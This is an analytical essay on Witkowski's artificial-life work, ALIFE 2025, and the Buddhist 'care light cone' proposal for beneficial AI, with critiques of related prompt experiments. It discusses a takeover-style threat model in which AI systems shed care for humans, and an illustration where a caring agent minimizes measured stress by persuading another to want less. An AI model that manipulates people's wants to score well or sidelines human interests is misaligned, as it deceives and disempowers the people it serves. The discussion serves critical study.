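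Workshops filled the first day. In *view from a Kyoto hotel window*, the researcher Susan Stepney (2025) describes a morning tutorial on neuroevolution and a wide range of afternoon talks on generative artificial life. Biehl, of Cross Labs, and three researchers from other institutions organized a workshop on goal-directed behavior. One of its questions was when it is justified to describe a nonliving physical system as goal-directed (ALIFE 2025). Biehl's 2022 paper with Virgo addresses a similar question.

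To reach a wider audience, the organizers also sold tickets to a public science evening, an industry expo and an art show, and brought in Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics. Witkowski held an online conversation with the artist Shlumper about artificial life, art and energy.

Attendance is not documented, but before the event ALIFE 2025 promised exhibitors an audience of more than 400 researchers, scientists and engineers. The best available count of papers is partial and comes from Plurigrid's *Asi alife2025*, a third-party index, which gives 337 pages and more than 80 papers for the companion proceedings. Witkowski and Adams edited these proceedings with three colleagues. Several of the papers put language models inside artificial life simulations.

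### Audrey Tang and the alignment debate

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, spoke at the conference on a keynote panel about open-endedness and plurality with Ha, Oka and Kenneth Stanley. Soon after returning from Kyoto, Tang discussed AI risk with plex, who thinks the rush toward superintelligence is likely to destroy humanity unless people coordinate or solve some very hard technical problems. They published the transcript.

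Tang drew on a theory about symbiogenesis that Agüera y Arcas had presented at the conference. In symbiogenesis, separate organisms merge into one. The mitochondria that power human cells, for example, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. A merged system can look like a single agent from outside but still be made up of several. Tang suggested that such a merger might be more stable than ordinary cooperation, where the strongest partner may eventually take over.

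plex doubted that people today would accept the mitochondrion's position. In a competition among powerful AI systems, the ones that spend less on looking after humans gain an advantage, and over many steps humans lose their influence. Preventing this would take a shared commitment among the strongest systems to protect humans and punish defectors. Tang agreed about the danger and proposed to build protection from the bottom up, with AI stewards that each care only about one community. plex thought a capable enough system would tend to outgrow such limits. Tang answered that bounded systems could offer better economic returns, and plex expected the opposite.

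Cross Labs' research bears on only a small part of this disagreement. Witkowski and Ikegami's cooperators survived among defectors, but all of those agents were equally simple, while plex is concerned about AI systems far more capable than the humans around them. Symbiogenesis is also a weak case for safety. Mitochondria have lasted, but they no longer live as free bacteria, and most people would not be satisfied with survival alone.

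Tang also mentioned a new Artificial Life Institute in Kyoto that was exploring these questions. Some conference participants visited it, according to a post that ALIFE Conference 2025 shared on October 7. Neither Tang nor the post names who runs the institute. It is in the same city and field as Cross Labs, but there is no documented tie between them.

### Events that other groups ran

Cross Labs supported an evening in Osaka on September 12, 2025, hosted by In Silence AI, which combines spiritual teaching and technology in what it calls a virtual ashram. In its invitation, *Artificial Life* (2025), In Silence AI sought companies that wanted to hire or work with researchers, and presented artificial life as a way through an expected "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest that has not happened. The two organizations were hard to separate that evening, because all three panelists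 had roles at In Silence AI. Adams advised it, the Cross Labs scientist Q. Tyrell Davis had co-founded it, and its founder, Jean Alfonso-Decena, was Witkowski's executive assistant.

Witkowski became involved in Hybrid Life before the institute existed. These special sessions ran at the annual artificial life conference from 2018 to 2022. *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022), a review that Witkowski co-wrote, divides the subject into augmentation, interaction and theories of agents. Augmentation joins an autonomous system to parts that are not autonomous. In one experiment, researchers connected cultured rat neurons to a wheeled robot, and the neurons learned a navigation task.

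Interaction involves two or more autonomous systems. Baltieri and colleagues argue that researchers can learn more by taking part in an interaction than by watching it, so a robot starling flying with a flock would reveal more about the flock than observation alone. Researchers have similarly varied the movements of "virtual plankton" to find out which ones make a small fish attack. Witkowski has also presented at *Life x Machine Harmony*, a workshop on communication between humans, animals and machines at CLEA, a research center in Brussels.

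The documented events in 2026 were part of ALIFE 2026, the artificial life conference in Waterloo, Canada, from August 17 to 21. *ALIFE2026 Program* (2026), the tentative schedule, lists Witkowski and Adams among the organizers of a hands-on tutorial on brain-computer interfaces. Adams was also due to help run a session on building cooperative agents and, with Alfonso-Decena and others, a workshop on teaching with artificial life. Neither Witkowski nor Adams was among the organizers of a separate workshop on the safety and security of groups of autonomous AI agents.

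## How Witkowski connects the work to beneficial AI

Witkowski's main argument for how research on living systems can help make AI beneficial is about care. He made it in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor et al., 2022), written with the Buddhist studies scholar Thomas Doctor, Elizaveta Solomonova, Bill Duane and the biologist Michael Levin. They argue that an agent becomes more intelligent by caring about more beings. If they are right, the most capable AI systems would also tend to be the kindest, and the compassion the institute promises on its website would help produce advanced AI rather than limit it.

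### Stress, care and the two light cones

Doctor and colleagues consider a cell, an animal or a program intelligent if it can reach a goal even when circumstances change. Such a system is driven by stress, the gap between its current state and its optimal state. A bacterium short of sugar is under stress in this sense, and so is a person with an unfinished plan. They use "stress" to translate the Sanskrit *duḥkha*, usually rendered as "suffering". They define care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify and seek that relief.

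Agents differ in the size of the goals they can pursue. An agent's cognitive light cone is the extent in space and time of its largest goals. The term comes from physics, where a light cone covers the events that light from a given point could reach. A bacterium manages the sugar around it with a little memory and prediction. A dog probably cannot care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can work toward goals that extend past their own deaths.

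The paper then distinguishes an agent's physical light cone, which contains the states it could get to from its present one, and its care light cone, which contains the states it cares about. In the paper's chess example, a player who has lost all their rooks and queens hopes for a checkmate that needs one of those pieces. That position is inside the player's care light cone but out of reach. Other positions can be reached by legal moves but are outside the care light cone because the player cannot look that far ahead.

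The example also exposes an ambiguity, because the care light cone measures foresight here, while the argument for beneficial AI depends on it measuring motivation. Doctor and colleagues add that a perfect player, who sees every possibility, would have a care light cone covering all possible boards. But that player would still want only to win, and seeing further would give it more ways to win without giving it more to care about.

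Doctor and colleagues then extend care to others. Every agent has feedback loops that measure and correct its own condition. If those loops also include the condition of others, the agent tries to relieve their stress too, so it has to understand and influence more of the world. Doctor and colleagues conclude that this necessarily increases its intelligence. A more intelligent agent notices more stress in others, which widens its care again. The conclusion that care increases intelligence is partly true by definition, because they have already defined intelligence as the capacity to find and seek relief from stress.

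Their best evidence comes from cells. Some cells join through gap junctions, channels that let molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. Nothing in a burst of calcium from an injury shows which cell it came from, so the connected cells all respond as if the injury were their own. They cooperate because the self they protect has grown, not because they have become less selfish. Together they can pursue goals that no single cell could represent, such as growing the right number of fingers. Cells that lose these connections may become cancerous, multiplying for themselves again and treating the rest of the body as their environment.

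Connected cells are a good example of how goals can grow, but this works because the cells cannot hide information from one another. People and AI systems exchange messages, which either side can withhold or falsify. The agents in Witkowski and Ikegami's swarms also had separate interests, and defectors repeatedly invaded groups of cooperators.

### The bodhisattva vow as a design principle

In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva's path begins with a vow to accept responsibility for the flourishing of all sentient beings and to seek complete knowledge in order to help them. Doctor and colleagues propose this vow as a practical design principle for AI. In their terms, the vow immediately makes the care light cone infinite but leaves the physical light cone unchanged.

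Witkowski and his coauthors accept that a person who takes the bodhisattva vow to help all beings would not notice a sudden change in ability. The benefit comes later, because someone with a goal they can never finish always has a reason to learn more. They think a vow to know everything would work less well, since curiosity alone gives an agent a reason to measure the world but not to change it.

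The vow also draws on the Buddhist teaching that a lasting, separate self is an illusion. They argue that an agent that understands this stops putting its own stress first and sees every being as equally worth caring for. That doesn't follow automatically, because the agent could just as well conclude that nobody, including itself, deserves care.

The later sections of the paper are about AI. In supervised learning, a loss function measures the distance between a program's output and the expected output. Doctor and colleagues treat this distance as a kind of stress, and they treat negative reward in reinforcement learning the same way. In their account, a person who instructs an AI system passes on some of their own stress, which becomes the system's objective. The system passes some back when it reports an error that the person needs to fix.

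Doctor and colleagues ask several things of AI builders:

- Develop protocols through which one system can signal its stress and another can relieve it, as a basis for artificial "Bodhisattva agents".
- Give AI systems the ability to recognize other sentient beings, including unfamiliar ones.
- Create only beings with a large capacity for compassion toward others.
- Look beyond neural networks, since living things solved problems long before neurons evolved.

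The paper offers directions more than a method. It has no training procedure or experiment, and its section on a mathematical representation of the vow gives no equation. A builder would still have to decide how to measure someone's stress, how to weigh one being against another, and who corrects the system when the measure is wrong. A column on Buddhistdoor, apparently by Doctor, makes a more modest case for the bodhisattva as a "North Star", a vision of what advanced AI should embody.

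### An illustration, and how it fails

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows what including another's stress could mean in practice. One agent is 2 units short of its target and another is 6 short. The first agent has 5 units to spend on either of them. It minimizes

s₁² + *w* · s₂²

where s₁ is its own remaining shortfall, s₂ is the other's, and *w* is how much it cares about the other.

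At *w* = 0, the agent spends 2 units on itself and leaves 3 unused. If *w* is above 0, it spends all 5, so the two shortfalls, s₁ and s₂, add up to 3. The best split has s₁ = *w* · s₂ as long as *w* is no more than 2. Above 2, the agent spends nothing on itself.

| Case | Spent on itself | Spent on the other | Own shortfall | Other's shortfall | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
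| *w* = 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| *w* = 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| *w* = 1, other's target lowered by 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Even a very small amount of care makes a large difference. At *w* = 0.01, the agent spends about 3.03 units on the other, of which it would otherwise have wasted 3 and spent about 0.03 on itself.

The last row shows the flaw. If the agent can, with little effort, persuade the other to want 6 units less, the measured stress falls to zero, which beats the score of 4.5 that honest help achieves at *w* = 1. The first agent counts this as a complete success even though the other has received nothing.

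Whether the care framework can rule this out depends on what "optimal" means. If a being's optimal state is whatever it wants, a persuasive system can change that state by changing what the being wants. If the optimal state is whatever is good for the being, someone has to decide what that is, which is a large part of the alignment problem. Doctor and colleagues use both "desired state" and "life-optimal conditions". Lehman's account of machine love raises the same question of whether to serve what people choose or what they need.

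Buddhism makes the question harder, because giving up a craving can be a real relief. Doctor and colleagues briefly consider dissolving goals, but say this would dissolve the self. They prefer enlarging goals to improve other beings' lives. The bodhisattva also promises to help beings reach their full potential, which should exclude talking them out of their needs because it is convenient. However, this protection comes from the content of the vow, since minimizing stress does not provide it.

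### Wide goals without kindness

Doctor and colleagues consider the objection that an agent with enormous goals could be cruel, such as someone who vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for personal pleasure. They reply that such a goal only looks infinite, because personal wants are limited and fairly predictable, while a bodhisattva has to discover and respond to the different needs of endless beings.

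They then consider a harder case, Māra, sometimes known as the Buddhist devil. Māra wants nothing for himself and works to keep every being from awakening, so his goals are as wide and as directed at others as the bodhisattva's. They answer that Māra only wants to keep things as they are, which requires less measuring and changing of the world than helping everyone transform.

Neither reply is very reassuring as a safety argument. To stop every being from changing, Māra would have to notice and counter whatever each of them tried, which might take as much intelligence as helping them. Ranking minds is also not enough, because a system bent on subjugation could be less intelligent than a bodhisattva and still far more intelligent than the people trying to stop it.

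The other worry is that highly capable systems may not need care. Doctor and colleagues suggest that revolutionary advances such as AGI require it, but progress since 2022 counts against this, at least in the everyday sense of care. Companies have made language models far more capable by training them to predict text and earn rewards, without any commitment to the welfare of all beings.

A defender could answer that a model trained to follow instructions has taken on its users' stress and so cares in the technical sense. But that is too weak a standard of care to reassure anyone, because the paper describes practical concern as being willing and able to spend energy to monitor and control something, which a guided missile does with its target.

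### Experiments with contemplative prompts

*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, a group that did not include Witkowski, comes nearest to an experimental test. It combines "boundless care" from the 2022 paper with three other Buddhist ideas: mindfulness (watching one's own reasoning), emptiness (treating every belief and goal as provisional) and non-duality (seeing no fundamental line between self and other).

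They suggest building care into an AI system by giving other beings' distress a high weight in the system's error signal, much like *w* in the example above. The same flaw could return, because a distress signal can stop when a person is better off or when the person merely stops sending it. Emptiness adds another problem, since a system that holds all its goals lightly would also hold care lightly unless its builders make an exception.

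In the first experiment, Laukkonen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of requests that could lead a model to give harmful answers. They ran each prompt on its own and with six kinds of added text. GPT-4o also scored every answer from 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Mean score | Gain over standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 |
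| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four ideas combined | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The combined prompt had an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.96, which means the gain was nearly as large as the typical spread of scores. Every gain except the one for emptiness was statistically significant.

It is less clear what the scores measure. Wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance made up 40% of the total, and the care prompt included an instruction to show compassionate concern, which overlaps with those criteria. In one example, a student who had not studied asked for help cheating on a test. The model gave a one-line refusal under the standard prompt and offered sympathy and study advice under the care prompt. The second answer is more useful, but neither helped the student cheat.

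The experiment also had no condition that simply told the model to think carefully about harm. The closest was "prior relaxation", which asked the model to first list its possible biases, the harms that might result, the ethical issues and the limits of its knowledge. That prompt alone achieved about three-fifths of the combined prompt's gain, so ordinary reflection, rather than anything specifically Buddhist, may explain much of the effect.

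In the second experiment, a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, played 50 ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against opponents that cooperated at different rates. Contemplative prompts made the model cooperate more, and most of them raised the two players' joint score. Laukkonen and colleagues report an effect size above 7. This is extremely large, probably because the model behaved consistently under each prompt, and less variation between games increases the effect size.

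This result, too, is close to a test of following instructions, since a model told that harming others harms the whole will tend to cooperate. But in the standard game, a player always scores more by defecting if the opponent's moves do not depend on the player's. The prompts therefore made the pair better off partly by making the model easier to exploit.

Both experiments changed only the prompt. Laukkonen and colleagues propose deeper methods, such as building the four ideas into a system's architecture, writing them into a constitution that guides its training, or rewarding them in its reasoning. They did not test these methods, and they warn that a system might comply with such a constitution only superficially. They also did not test a model on a long task in which it could gain by deceiving someone. Because they did not measure whether care made the models more capable, the main claim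 of the 2022 paper remains untested.

Related ideas have nevertheless reached people at the largest AI companies. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Levin is also a co-author, as is Fernando Rosas, who gave one of the Cross Roads talks, but Witkowski is not. David Dalrymple, who had led a British program on mathematical guarantees for AI safety, announced a similar idea in April 2026. One of his names for it, in Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, is "Bodhisattva as an Alignment Target". His proposal has no documented link to the 2022 paper.

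### Technology as a partner and what people may owe it

Doctor and colleagues mostly discuss what an agent should care about. In later papers, Witkowski also considers how people should treat the agent. *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023) develops the 2022 ideas into a stress-care-intelligence (SCI) feedback loop. ("Autopoietic" systems produce and maintain themselves.) In this loop, any intelligent agent, living or engineered, responds to a perceived mismatch between what is and what should be. People and machines pass stress between their loops, so the paper treats technology as a partner, with integration and mutual respect as the default.

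The loop neatly describes very different agents without assuming that each has a fixed self, but it is less convincing as a basis for ethics. A thermostat also responds to a gap between the actual temperature and what it should be, but that "should" is not a moral one. Mutual respect also does not settle whether a person may switch off a system that is working to maintain itself.

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, consider more carefully when an artificial system would matter morally for its own sake, a property they call moral considerability. They compare three approaches:

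- **Utilitarian:** What counts is the capacity for pleasure and suffering. If a dog can feel half as much as a person, its interests get about half the weight.
- **Deontological:** Some beings are ends in themselves, and others have duties toward them that good consequences cannot override. A duty never to torture is one example.
- **Eudaimonistic:** What counts is flourishing, and acting with virtues such as kindness and fairness.

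Artificial beings are difficult cases for all three theories. A system with superhuman pleasures might deserve more moral weight than a person on a utilitarian view, and perhaps on a eudaimonistic one if it could flourish more. A system that splits and merges at will is a problem for theories of individual rights because it is unclear how many individuals there are. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel do not choose among the theories, but they suggest that moral considerability may come in degrees and that life without consciousness might have some. They point out that most people would hesitate to wipe out microbes on another planet, and that scientific curiosity may not be the only reason.

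In the 2022 paper, Doctor and colleagues propose judging our duties to a being by how much it cares, or could come to care, about others. By that standard, we would owe little to a creature that suffered terribly but could never care about anyone else. The three approaches in the 2024 paper improve on this by giving better reasons to help such a creature.

Witkowski and Schwitzgebel also argue that creators have special duties to the beings they make, like those of a parent to a child or an owner to a pet, because they chose to bring into existence something vulnerable and dependent that could not consent in advance. They recommend that designers avoid building AI systems whose claim to humanlike moral status would be unclear. They also recommend designing systems to evoke emotional responses that suit their real moral status, so that people don't fall in love with a product that has none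 or mistreat a being that has it.

The first policy is hard to reconcile with the plan to build bodhisattva agents. A machine with its own stress and an open-ended concern for others could be the kind of unclear case that builders should avoid under the policy. The policy would also restrict artificial life researchers, who deliberately work near the boundary between living and nonliving things.

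The paper's description of AI's abilities is out of date. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel wrote that AI was probably still in its infancy. They repeated a 2019 comment by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that it was nowhere near as intelligent as a two-year-old, and said that chatbots made errors few humans would. Language models now solve problems that most experts cannot. The paper's moral argument does not depend on those remarks, and rapid progress makes its questions more urgent. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel acknowledge the risk AI poses to people but say little about how to protect them.

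### Witkowski's statements in 2025 and 2026

Witkowski's recent public statements on AI safety are few and general. Better Societies lists him among the "AI safety experts" for an accelerator program on existential threats from AI, but his profile there does not describe his views. His 2026 statements for Cognisee are about collective intelligence and the limits of scaling.

The fullest recent account of his views on human-centered AI is nexxworks' *Inside Tokyo* (2025), which a marketer at a business-tour company wrote after a group visited Cross Labs. It paraphrases him, so it is only a rough guide. He said that building technology that understands people requires artists and philosophers as well as engineers, and that Japan gives researchers time to think. He also said that every technology carries cultural assumptions, so people should ask who built it, for whom and why. Those questions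 also apply to his own framework, because whoever builds a caring machine has to decide whose stress it takes into account.
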